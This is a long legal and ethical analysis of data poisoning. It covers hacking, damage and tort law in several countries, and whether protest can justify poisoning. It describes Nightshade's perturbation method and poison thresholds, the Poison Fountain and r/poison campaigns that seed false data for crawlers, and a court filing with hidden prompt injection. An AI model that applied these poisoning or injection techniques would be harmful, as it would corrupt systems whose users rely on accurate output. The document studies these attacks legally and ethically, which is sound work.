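Someone who breaks into the company's database to change stored ratings has accessed it without authorisation, and so risks prosecution for two further damage offences that depend on such access. Causing damage recklessly is enough for one of them. The other requires no particular state of mind about the damage, as long as the access was intentional and resulted in both damage and loss.

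One passage in *Van Buren* may strengthen the case against poisoners, although the decision was not about the offence of intentional damage. To show that the CFAA was not meant for misuse of information, the majority pointed out that its definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms—such as the corruption of files". A poisoner changes the model, which is much closer to corrupting a file than Van Buren's search was, since his search left the database unchanged.

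### Penalties, thresholds and lawsuits under the CFAA

Intentional damage of any size is at least a minor offence, punishable by up to a year in prison. The maximum for a first offence rises to ten years if the damage causes one of six listed harms. These include a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, and the actual or potential impairment of somebody's medical diagnosis or treatment. Poisoning a dosing system could therefore be a serious crime even if a doctor noticed the error before any patient took the drug. Offenders who knowingly or recklessly cause serious bodily injury face up to 20 years, and those who knowingly or recklessly cause death face up to life.

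"Loss" for the $5,000 threshold includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. A company that had to search its training data for false ratings and retrain a model would usually spend more than $5,000.

Victims can also sue, within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. They must show one of the first five listed harms, because damage to ten computers is not enough by itself. The company behind the symptom checker could claim the cost of repairing it.

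The patient's claim is more doubtful. She must first have suffered "damage" or "loss", and the Supreme Court has tied both words to harm to computers and data, so a hospital bill may not count. On the other hand, physical injury is one of the five harms, and Congress limited claimants to economic damages only if they rely solely on the $5,000 loss, which suggests that it expected injured people to sue. The same section rules out claims for negligent design of software, so she could not use it against the company.

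### Computer offences in Britain and the rest of Europe

Legislators elsewhere have also made damage an offence in its own right, though the wording varies in ways that matter for poisoning.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | "any unauthorised act in relation to a computer" | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intending the impairment or being reckless about it |
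| EU Directive 2013/40, article 4 | "seriously hindering or interrupting the functioning of an information system", including by "inputting computer data" | Intent |
| EU Directive 2013/40, article 5 | "deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data" | Intent |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, article 4 | "damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression of computer data" | Intent |
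| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, article 5 | "serious hindering" of a computer system's functioning, including by inputting data | Intent |
| German Criminal Code, section 303a | Unlawfully deleting, suppressing, altering or making data unusable ("löscht, unterdrückt, unbrauchbar macht oder verändert") | Intent, which in German law includes accepting a risk that one recognises |

The British offence fits poisoning best. The harms it lists include impairing "the operation of any such program or the reliability of any such data", and poisoning makes data unreliable. It is also the only offence in the table for which recklessness is enough. A person who realises that false ratings may corrupt the symptom checker, knows that the company would not allow them, and sends them anyway could be guilty without wanting the model to fail. The American offence of intentional damage would not apply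 to that person. The maximum sentence in Britain is ten years.

An act is unauthorised under the British statute if the person responsible for the computer has not consented to it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. He argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court agreed that such consent is normally implied, but held that it did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a company with a feedback form consents to ordinary feedback, but not to submissions meant to poison its model.

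The EU directive and the Budapest Convention oblige states to create offences rather than punish anyone directly. Both require the conduct to be "without right". The directive lets member states leave out minor cases, and the convention lets its parties limit the offence of data interference to conduct that causes serious harm.

Poisoning fits neither of their two kinds of offence well. Outsiders mostly add new data, and "inputting" appears only in the articles on system interference, which require serious hindrance to a system's functioning. A prosecutor would have to argue that a model that runs normally but gives dangerous answers has stopped functioning. The articles on data interference don't require such hindrance, but they concern data that somebody damages or alters. The prosecutor could argue that a model's parameters are also data, and that the poisoner alters them through the designer's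 training procedure. That is an accurate account of poisoning, but a court would have to accept that the poisoner, and not the designer, altered the parameters.

Section 303a of the German code raises the same difficulty. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, may be more useful to a prosecutor. It expressly covers entering or transmitting data with the aim of harming another person, if this seriously disrupts data processing of essential importance to someone.

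### What courts and regulators have done so far

No American court appears to have decided whether poisoning training data violates the CFAA, so the argument rests on the words of the statute and on cases about other kinds of interference. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA (section 1030) against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order might cover a poisoner who generated false examples with a language model, but only if poisoning violates the CFAA.

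One American judge has punished an attempt to manipulate an AI system, though not under hacking law. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a litigant who hid instructions in tiny white text in a court document, telling any AI system that read it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and banned him from filing documents electronically. The litigant was trying to trick a finished model, not poison its training data. The judge could also rely on a court's power over people who appear before it, which does not extend to strangers on the internet.

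A Chinese criminal case concerned training data more directly, but the defendant was an insider. An engineer who wanted to free up space for private work ran code that deleted 89 terabytes of his employer's models and training data over 17 hours. In June 2026, a Beijing court upheld his sentence of five years and ten months for damaging a computer information system, according to Changjiang Cloud News's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026). National Business Daily's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) treats the judgment as the first to define how criminal law protects an AI company's core assets. The judgment confirms that training data can be the object of such a crime, but leaves open whether adding false data is equivalent to deleting real data.

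China also provides the clearest sign that regulators can act against outsiders without hacking law. Some Chinese firms offer "generative engine optimisation", which means publishing material so that chatbots find and recommend a client's products. This can be honest marketing, but it can also involve invented rankings and fake expert reviews. Chen and Zhu (2026), two competition law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that the country's advertising and unfair competition laws already prohibit the dishonest kind. Publishing a false commercial claim can be an offence by itself, so a regulator does not necessarily have to prove that a chatbot repeated the claim or that the claim deceived any customer.

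That avoids the hardest question in the American analysis, which is whether the system was damaged. Chen and Zhu add that a regulator accusing a firm of disrupting the chatbot itself would need evidence of technical interference, and that one wrong answer would not be enough. Enforcement has begun, and Southern Metropolis Daily's *“喂AI假信息”帮客户虚假宣传 一公司被罚* (2026) reports that a company was fined for feeding false information to AI systems to promote its clients. This route applies only to commercial claims, so it would not cover someone who poisons a model out of malice or for political reasons.

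### Who could sue a poisoner

Private claims could fill some of the gaps. In *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance search American civil law for claims that might succeed against people who plant false information in training sets. They base their conclusions on comparing the elements of each claim with an imagined attack, not on lawsuits over poisoning. They wrote the article with ChatGPT and warn that they may have missed relevant work. Who could bring each claim depends on how the poisoning caused harm.

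People the poisoner lied about have the most familiar claim. If somebody plants false statements about a surgeon and a chatbot repeats them, the surgeon could sue for defamation. She would have to show that the statements were false, were published and harmed her reputation. Tomlinson and colleagues expect it to be hard to link the chatbot's words to the planted data. But a poisoner who puts the lie on a public web page has already published it, so the surgeon could sue over the page without proving anything about the model. She would have to prove that link only to recover for the extra harm from the chatbot's answers.

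Two related claims do not require the planted material to be false. A person could sue for invasion of privacy if the material reveals private facts about them and the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and of no legitimate public concern. They could rely on the right of publicity if the material leads a model to use their name or likeness commercially without their consent.

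Tomlinson and colleagues think that users who trusted a poisoned model's output could sue the poisoner for fraud. The users would have to prove that the poisoner knowingly misrepresented an important fact and intended to deceive, and that they reasonably relied on the misrepresentation and suffered harm. The patient with the symptom checker would have trouble proving reliance, because she never saw the false ratings and relied only on the advice. The company relied on the ratings when it trained on them, so its fraud claim looks stronger.

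The company might also claim conversion, which means interfering with another person's property. Courts traditionally confined this to physical objects, but some have extended it to intangible property, and a training set might qualify. Nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the use or enjoyment of property, is harder to apply. Tomlinson and colleagues compare drowning out accurate information with poisoned data to playing a stereo so loudly that a distant neighbour can no longer hear the birds. They admit that the fit is imperfect. A nuisance claim is still attractive because a court can order the person responsible to stop.

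Misappropriation is weaker still. It means using another person's property or information without permission for one's own benefit, and the suggested example is an investor who poisons training data to promote his own investments. It is hard to say what he took, though Tomlinson and colleagues suggest it might be access to accurate information. They also note that the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, does not accept misappropriation as a separate claim.

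They expect difficulty proving intent or tracing the harm back to the poisoned data in nearly all of these claims. They propose a new claim, "data defamation", for anyone harmed when a person deliberately puts false or defamatory information into a training set and a model trained on it then produces false or defamatory output. In proposing it, they also concede that existing claims fit poisoning badly. The new claim would cover economic as well as reputational harm, subject to constitutional protection for free speech, so the patient might benefit from it. She would still have to prove that the planted data caused the output.

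A company may do better with a simpler claim, for breach of contract. The terms of service in Siva Kumar and colleagues' analysis, which are based on Google's, forbid users to interfere with or disrupt the service. A user who agreed to such terms and then poisoned the model has probably broken them. The company would not have to show that the model was damaged in the CFAA's sense or that the user got past any barrier. *Van Buren* makes it much harder to treat such a breach as a federal crime but does not affect a contract claim under state law. SC Media's report on the Black Hat talk suggests that defenders might have better luck with contracts because a well-drafted agreement could apply to any kind of attack.

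However, a contract binds only the people who make it. Someone who publishes a poisoned web page and waits for a scraper has usually not agreed to any contract. The patient has no contract with the poisoner either, so she would have to rely on fraud or another claim that does not require one.

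## The case that the law leaves much poisoning unpunished

Hacking law, like contract law, may miss many poisoners. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied the CFAA to five hypothetical attacks on learning systems, including one poisoning attack, and found it unclear in each case whether the statute covered the attack.

### Skateboarders and a faulty poker machine

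A financial start-up wants to score people's creditworthiness by how much risk they take. It invites internet users to submit examples of behaviour and rate them from risky to risk averse, then trains a model on the results. A group of teenagers sends in thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated risk averse. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan from the company and later defaults.

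Calo and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, the teenagers exploited a design flaw to plant a false link between skateboarding and creditworthiness. The CFAA would certainly have applied if they had got past a security measure and written the same link into the model by hand. In the second, the start-up asked the public for ratings, and the teenagers supplied some while following the company's badly chosen rules.

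The second reading relies on *United States v. Kane*. John Kane, a video poker player in Las Vegas, found a bug that let him raise the stake on a hand he had already won, so an $820 win paid $8,200. Federal prosecutors charged him and a friend under the CFAA, and in 2012 a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the charge. Orrick's *Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2013) explains that employers limit access with policies, passwords or encryption, but the casino had set no comparable restrictions on its customers. The government dropped the rest of its case in November 2013. Calo and colleagues argue that the start-up could not sue the teenagers, just as the poker machine's designer could not sue Kane.

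*Kane* is thin support for that. It was a magistrate's recommendation in an unpublished case, and it concerned fraud by means of unauthorised access. Kane did not change the machine, which had the same bug before and after he played, whereas the teenagers changed the model. So the case helps a poisoner mainly against the access offences, which *Van Buren* has since narrowed anyway, and much less against the charge of intentional damage. (Calo and colleagues also write that the court accepted the poker machine as a "protected computer". The magistrate held that it was not one, because it had no connection to the wider world. An online lender's servers would have no such escape.)

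Conduct that falls outside the CFAA can still be unlawful. In *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2012), the law professor Orin Kerr wrote that Kane's scheme sounded like ordinary theft or fraud under state law. The teenager who took the loan might likewise face a fraud claim.

### Whether an invitation amounts to permission

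Kane argued that the software set the limits of play, so anything it allowed was authorised. A poisoner can make the same argument about a feedback form. Kerr tentatively agreed with the result in *Kane* but not with this reasoning, because every successful hacker finds something the computer will let them do, and so nobody could ever break the CFAA.

Australia's High Court had already rejected a similar defence. A man named Kennison closed his bank account, kept his card, and withdrew A$200 from a cash machine that was offline and could not check his balance. He argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine to pay. The court said that the machine "could not give the bank's consent in fact". In *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (The Laboratorium, 2013), the law professor James Grimmelmann concludes that the test has to be what a reasonable person in the user's position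 would think the owner meant to allow.

Grimmelmann found Kane's case hard even under that test, because gamblers expect to exploit each other's mistakes, and casinos cannot prosecute people for counting cards in their heads. Unlike a casino, a lender collecting ratings is not playing against its contributors, so most people would understand that it wanted honest answers, though they might also think that anyone asked for an opinion may give a silly one. Grimmelmann's larger complaint is that such a test is a poor basis for sending people to prison, because it depends on social habits that users have to guess at.

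For the damage offence, *United States v. Thomas* (2017) is a better guide than *Kane*. An IT manager, angry that his employer had dismissed a colleague, deleted more than 600 files, disabled backups and diverted executives' emails. He argued that he had authorization because his job gave him control of these systems. The federal appeals court upheld his conviction. According to Justia, the offence covers anyone who lacked permission for "that particular act of damage". The law blog 600 Camp adds that the court did not apply the decisions Thomas relied on because they concerned access to computers, not damage to them.

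On that reasoning, permission to rate pictures does not include permission to ruin the model. The teenagers can still argue that the start-up had asked for ratings and that each of theirs, taken alone, was the kind it wanted. Thomas had no such argument, because nobody had asked him to delete those files.

The company's rules or warnings could settle whether the teenagers thought it consented. If its form required honest ratings and limited each person to one account, teenagers who invented hundreds of identities could hardly claim to have misunderstood. A direct warning would be stronger evidence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a CFAA violation where the defendant kept sending automated messages to Facebook users after Facebook demanded that he stop. That case concerned access and came before *Van Buren*, but someone who ignores such a demand cannot plausibly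 claim to have thought the company consented.

### Poison that the designer comes to collect

A poisoner who has a website doesn't have to submit anything to a company, because the company's scraper copies her pages and the company decides to train on them. She has a right to change her own pages, and it seems odd to say that she transmitted something to a computer she never contacted.

The company that scraped the data may itself be liable. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that scraping is not inherently illegal in the United States but can lead to claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and even violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026) describes how some organisations deliberately poison the data they publish and also use paywalls, terms of service and robots.txt, a file that lists pages scrapers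 should leave alone. A company that ignored such restrictions and then complained of poisoning would be objecting to the quality of data it had been told not to take.

It is harder to say that a website owner caused damage by posting a false sentence than by hiding a virus on the site. Someone who hides a virus cannot escape liability by pointing out that the victims chose to visit. But a virus acts on the visitor's computer as soon as it arrives, while a false sentence does nothing until a designer decides to use it for training.

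A prosecutor would have a better case with evidence that the owner wrote the pages for a particular company's scraper and expected the company to train on them. Suspicion would also fall on someone who took over a web address because it appeared on a published list of training data. That person has no established site to protect, and an innocent reason for filling the new one with mislabelled pictures would be hard to find.

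### Damage to a system that is supposed to change

Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that it is hard to say when an open-ended system like Tay has been damaged, and the same is true of the credit-scoring system. Every rating changes the start-up's model, as it is meant to, so change alone cannot be damage. A court needs a standard for telling a bad change from a good one.

The start-up did not know how cautious skateboarders are, which is presumably why it asked the public. If skateboarders repay their loans more reliably than other people, the teenagers' answers improved the model.

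A court could avoid this puzzle by asking whether the owner can still use the system for its purpose. In *Pulte Homes*, the case about the union's flood of calls and emails, the appeals court counted a transmission as damage if it reduced the company's ability to use its data or systems. Tay arguably meets that test, since Microsoft had to withdraw it within a day. The start-up could train a second model without the teenagers' pictures and compare how well the two models predict defaults. A large difference would be good evidence of impairment, unlike the single bad loan, since some borrowers default under any scoring system.

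Judges may also read the CFAA more broadly when lives are at risk. Calo and colleagues cite *United States v. Mitra*, in which a court treated a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system as a transmission under the statute. A court would probably be more willing to apply the CFAA to a poisoned symptom checker than to a poisoned entertainment chatbot.

### Proving intent

A prosecutor may struggle to prove that the teenagers meant to impair the system. The teenagers might say they were joking, or that they really consider skateboarding a careful sport. With only a single rating as evidence, it would be almost impossible to disprove either claim.

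Thousands of identical ratings are harder to explain as innocent. In *United States v. Carlson* (2006), the defendant had directed thousands of emails at a single address, and the court found that he knew the damage this could do and was motivated by it. People also incriminate themselves. Before the FBI had contacted him, Thomas told the friend whose dismissal had led to the case that he might have broken the law, and when the friend asked which law, Thomas named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

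A financial motive is also evidence of purpose. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal Podcast, an interviewer said she and her friends had repeated "soy milk" into their phones to see whether they could fill their advertisements with it. Calo replied that the example would look different if they had been doing it to sell soy milk. Profit makes the joke defence less believable, though it does not prove an intention to cause damage. The defence is especially difficult for the teenager who borrowed the money, because if he expected the false link to get him the loan, he must have wanted the model to learn it.

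### Lies that the Constitution protects

American law may be unable to punish even a deliberate falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about having received military honours. According to an analysis cited by Tomlinson and colleagues, five justices agreed that lies about subjects such as history, religion and the social sciences are generally protected. Congress therefore probably could not ban someone from publishing an invented history of a town merely because a chatbot might learn it.

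The law protects opinions more strongly than lies. Newspaper columnists regularly use several of the techniques that Tomlinson and colleagues list as ways to subvert a training set, such as repeating a claim, choosing only favourable facts or using emotional language.

A prosecutor would answer that the CFAA punishes damage whether or not the information transmitted was true. That worked well enough in *Pulte Homes*, where the number of messages clogged the company's systems regardless of their content. Poisoned text is different because its content changes the model. A judge might decide that punishing the author for that change comes close to punishing the content, and demand a much stronger justification. No court seems to have faced the question.

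The Constitution protects lies much less when they defame someone or obtain money by fraud. An author who invents a town's history is therefore much safer legally than one who invents a surgeon's criminal record or plants false dosing advice to sell a drug. Tomlinson and colleagues add that public safety or national security might justify restricting some otherwise protected speech.

### One contributor among thousands

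Suppose the dose adviser has 10,000 honest reports averaging 10 mg, and 1,000 people each send one false report of 100 mg. The recommended dose rises to

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10 + 1{,}000 \times 100}{11{,}000} \approx 18.2 \text{ mg}$$

Removing any one of the false reports would have lowered the figure by less than 0.01 mg. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and each of the thousand defendants can truthfully answer yes.

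The answer will not protect them if they planned it together. The law commonly holds people who act together responsible for the joint result, and the CFAA also punishes conspiracy. Pulte sued the union rather than the individual callers. *Sixth Circuit* (Balasubramani, 2011) reports that the company accused the union of hiring an auto-dialling service and urging its members to "bombard" sales offices and three executives. The teenagers also acted as a group, so a court could add their ratings together.

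A crowd without a plan is much harder to hold liable. If Walker was right that Tay's users needed no coordination to be rude to it, many of them may have done nothing that a court could connect to the final result. They would be liable, if at all, only for what they themselves wrote.

The objection also does little to help someone who attacks a narrow target. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, one person could have supplied all the poisoned records that changed a model's choice of financial headlines.

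### Who else a broad reading would catch

Calo and colleagues had another reason to hesitate over the first reading of the skateboarding case. If tricking a learning system counts as hacking, a traveller who wears makeup that defeats facial recognition at an airport might be committing a federal crime. The statute requires less proof of harm when the computer belongs to the government and is used for national security or the justice system. It also punishes attempts, so Calo and colleagues wonder whether someone who wears such makeup all day, wherever they go, could be guilty too.

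This warning has less force against a rule confined to poisoning. Makeup fools a trained model but doesn't change it, so a court could punish lasting damage to a model without punishing the traveller. But some people who want to avoid surveillance might also poison models, for example by posting mislabelled photographs of themselves so that a face recognition company's model misidentifies them. A court that read "damage" broadly could punish them too.

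Security researchers face more legal risk. The CFAA has no exception for research, whereas the main US law against circumventing copyright protection has one for encryption research. Good intentions may not protect them either. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable* (2011), which concerned an internet provider that sent signals to its customers' computers to slow down file sharing, the court held that a transmission need not be malicious to violate the act. A researcher who poisons a live system to show that it is vulnerable has deliberately changed it, even if she then reports the flaw.

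Other researchers only break terms of service. On the podcast, David O'Hair, one of Calo's co-authors, gave the example of people who invent profiles on housing websites to test for discrimination. A federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that a planned study of this kind would not be a crime, and *Van Buren* has since made prosecution much less likely. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

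Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that strict terms mostly deter researchers, who may abandon a test or keep quiet about its results, while attackers ignore the terms. They expected a narrow CFAA to make systems safer, because companies that could not rely on legal threats would have to build better defences. Calo and colleagues wanted Congress to exempt research into the resilience of AI and limit prosecutors' discretion, while giving companies stronger incentives to make their systems hard to trick. Even Kilovaty, who wants hacking law to cover some manipulation of chatbots, accepts in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that other manipulation may be protected speech or security research.

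### Five cases

The table sets out how American law would probably treat five kinds of poisoning.

| Case | Likely legal result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a company's private dataset and changing its records | A crime under both the access and the damage provisions of the CFAA | Low. The break-in is an offence even if the court doubts that the model was damaged |
| Sending thousands of false ratings from invented accounts after the company has demanded a stop | Probably a breach of contract, and plausibly intentional damage | Moderate. The warning disposes of consent, but the company must still show that the model was impaired |
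| The teenagers' skateboarding pictures, sent to a form with no rules | Possibly intentional damage. The borrower may also face a fraud claim | High. Consent, damage and intent are all open to dispute |
| Publishing false material on one's own website for scrapers to collect | Probably no hacking offence, though defamation, fraud or advertising law may apply to the content | Moderate to high. Proof that the owner aimed at a particular company's model could change the result |
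| Posting a joke on a forum that a model later repeats as fact | No liability, unless the joke defames somebody | Low. The author did not mean to impair anything |

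## What outsiders owe ethically, and whether protest can justify poisoning

Someone who fills her own website with false material for scrapers to collect will probably never be taken to court, but she may still have done wrong. An ethical duty not to poison doesn't depend on a statute, on what counts as authorisation, or on whether the poisoning caused "damage" in the CFAA's sense. It also applies when no prosecutor could prove the poisoner's intent, since she knows what she meant to do.

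Some acts are wrong even though the law does not reach them. A court would struggle to hold anyone liable if a thousand people with no common plan each sent the dose adviser one false report. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by too little for the victim to notice. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly, because together they cause severe pain. The people who send the false reports also act wrongly, at least if they know that others are doing it too.

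Breaking the law is also sometimes ethically permissible. Breaking into a government's servers to corrupt a system that picks out dissidents for arrest would be a crime almost everywhere, but many people would admire it.

### Why poisoning is usually wrong

Most poisoning is wrong because it harms people who rely on the system. A patient who ends up in hospital after following a poisoned symptom checker's advice had no dispute with the attacker and could not tell that anyone had tampered with the advice. How serious the wrong is depends on what people use the system for, since corrupted advice on drug doses could kill someone, while a corrupted limerick would do little harm.

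Poisoning may deceive the people who rely on the data even if it harms none of them. A company that asks for ratings to train a medical model takes them as honest opinions, and patients trust the model's advice. A designer who takes material against its owner's wishes is owed less honesty, much as most people think a householder may lie to a burglar about what is in the safe. But that does not excuse a lie that also reaches people who have taken nothing, such as the model's users.

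Poisoners also damage sources that other people share. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum, said they would ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies selling these treatments had been secretly planting posts there for chatbots to pick up. The ban also shuts out members with honest questions about the treatments. In *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, 404 Media doubts whether volunteer moderators and Wikipedia's volunteer editors can keep such manipulation out over time. Volunteers have to clean up planted material whether it comes from a drug seller or a protester.

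### People who teach a system badly by accident

Many people give learning systems bad data without meaning to. Suppose a patient knows that a symptom checker learns from ratings, and she taps "helpful" on everything just to close the window. She has been careless with other people's safety, though she is not a poisoner. She could easily have skipped the rating. But she does not owe the company expert labour, and since it chose to rely on unpaid strangers, it should expect some hurried ratings.

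People who don't know that a system is learning from them can hardly have a duty to give it accurate data. Websites use picture puzzles to check that visitors are human, and Google has used the answers to improve its image recognition. Visitors who clicked on the wrong squares usually had no idea that their answers would be used this way. If anyone is to blame for the bad labels, it is whoever collected them without explaining what they were for. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had less of an excuse, because the company had told them that chatting with it would make it smarter.

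People may learn only after publishing something that a model has picked it up. Suppose a satirist writes, for human readers, that swallowing a whole packet of pills cures hiccups, and then discovers that a health chatbot is repeating the claim. She did nothing wrong by publishing the joke, but most people would think she should now label it as one, since that would take a minute and might prevent an injury. If she leaves it unlabelled in the hope that the chatbot will mislead more people, she is doing something close to deliberate poisoning.

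### Nightshade

Artists have the most sympathetic case for an exception. Image generators learn from pictures and captions that companies scrape from the web, often without asking. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that artists who object can join opt-out lists or ask crawlers to keep away, but companies are free to ignore these requests, and nobody can reliably check whether they have. The researchers built the Nightshade poisoning tool to give companies a reason to comply.

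It extends the method behind Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned dog pictures from a single target to a whole concept. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for a small alteration $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| < \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the artist's picture, say of a dog, and $a$ is a picture of something unrelated, say a cat. $F$ converts a picture into the features that an image generator works with, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of features are, and $\epsilon$ limits how visible the alteration can be. To a person, the altered picture is still a dog with an accurate caption. A generator that trains on it, however, gets cat-like features paired with the word "dog". After enough such pictures, it draws cats when users ask for dogs.

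Shan and colleagues tested this on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and further trained three large existing models, including a version of Stable Diffusion called SDXL, on 100,000 new pictures. Corrupting a concept took 500 to 1,000 crudely mislabelled pictures, but only about 100 Nightshade pictures. Even with 50, 70–80% of the generator's images did not show what the user had asked for. The attack also succeeded at least 72% of the time when the researchers prepared 200 pictures with a different model from the one they were attacking.

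So few pictures can be enough because they are diluted only by unaltered pictures of the same subject. In a public dataset of 600 million pictures, 0.047% were associated with "fantasy" or closely related words. To corrupt a concept in the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures had to equal about 2% of the unaltered pictures related to that concept. If that ratio held across the whole dataset, corrupting "fantasy" would take about 5,600 poisoned pictures, and "portrait", a much more common subject, about 390,000. The figure of 100 therefore applies to a small model or a modest update. One artist could not do much to a large model trained from scratch, but thousands might if they chose the same concepts, and Shan and colleagues suggest that owners could coordinate in this way.

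The damage also spreads to related concepts. A hundred pictures aimed at one concept in SDXL corrupted that concept 85% of the time and its nearest neighbours 76% of the time, but did not affect unrelated concepts. Poisoning "dog" therefore also harms people who ask for a "puppy" or a "husky". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this spread to related concepts sharing structure in the space where the model represents meanings. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled SDXL's imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. Poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, made SDXL much worse at drawing anything. That took 25,000 altered pictures, which would be a fifth of the training data if the update again included 100,000 unaltered ones.

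Later work makes Nightshade look like a much weaker protection. Anyone can run the tool, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, could alter pictures themselves and train a detector on them. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no ordinary ones. It could also remove the alteration. Shan and colleagues had argued that artists would benefit even if companies learned to detect Nightshade, because the companies would then leave those pictures out. With LightShed, a company can clean the pictures and train on them anyway. Foerster and her colleagues said they wanted to warn artists and encourage better tools. By then, according to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that makes an artist's style harder to imitate, almost nine million times.

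### Poison Fountain and r/poison

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, has a much broader aim than protecting pictures. According to Futurism, its organisers write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They ask website owners to include links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data, which SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes as computer code with subtle logic errors. The campaign's Reddit forum has a target of one terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town.

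Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. Any member who poisons their own employer's data is an insider, but the website owners who help are mostly outsiders. One member told The Register that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

A separate Reddit group also started in January 2026 and has about 45,000 members. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, calls it r/poison, but other reports call it r/poisonAI. Its members post absurd made-up claims and call their forum "the world's #1 source for Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!" According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, they want to show how readily AI models present false statements as fact.

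They succeeded in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search tool gave users the answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In the group's story, he caught it when JD Vance bit him. The tool cited a fake news article, so this was probably a case of corrupted retrieval rather than a poisoned model. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, and corrected the answer.

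Robbie Fordyce, a media scholar at Monash University in Australia, told Gray that such groups do much the same thing as brands that publish material to influence chatbots. If he is right, the group's methods are no defense, and it needs to have a better purpose than the brands or do less harm.

### Whether poisoning can be civil disobedience

Three other Monash scholars offered such a purpose in an April 2026 article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. They argue that if AI companies, with the state's approval, undermine people's rights to privacy, copyright and secure work, among other things, then poisoning their data may be ethical civil disobedience even if it is illegal. They compare poisoning to the 13-month bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. They also quote the political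 philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

Rawls would probably have doubted that protest can justify data poisoning. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. He thought it was generally justified only against clear and substantial injustice, and only after normal political appeals had failed.

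Rawls insisted on publicity because he saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and people cannot respond to an appeal they never notice. Poison Fountain and r/poison are public as campaigns, but each poisoned page works best if the company collecting it doesn't recognise it as poisoned. Nightshade is easier to reconcile with openness, because an artist can announce that her site contains altered pictures without marking which ones. The announcement also strengthens the deterrent, since a company that doesn't know about the poison has no reason to stay away.

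Artists also meet the condition of last resort better than Poison Fountain does. Few individual illustrators can afford to sue an image generator's maker, as Disney and Universal did in 2025. Even Getty Images, a large photography agency, lost most of its case against Stability AI in London that November. Rawls asked only that people try enough remedies to conclude reasonably that further attempts would be fruitless. An artist whose opt-outs companies keep ignoring comes close to meeting that standard. Poison Fountain's organisers relied on a prediction that regulation would not be enough, although, as Futurism noted, many groups were still campaigning for it and copyright owners were still suing.

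The campaign does worst on accepting the penalty, which Rawls thought helps to convince the public that protesters are sincere and respect the law in general. The police arrested Parks under her own name. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the person who told The Register about Poison Fountain asked for anonymity "for obvious reasons". The main one was a job at a major technology company. An artist who posts altered pictures under her own name can meet the condition of accepting the penalty, but she may not have broken any law. In that case there is no penalty to accept and her act isn't civil disobedience, so she needs only to show that it is right.

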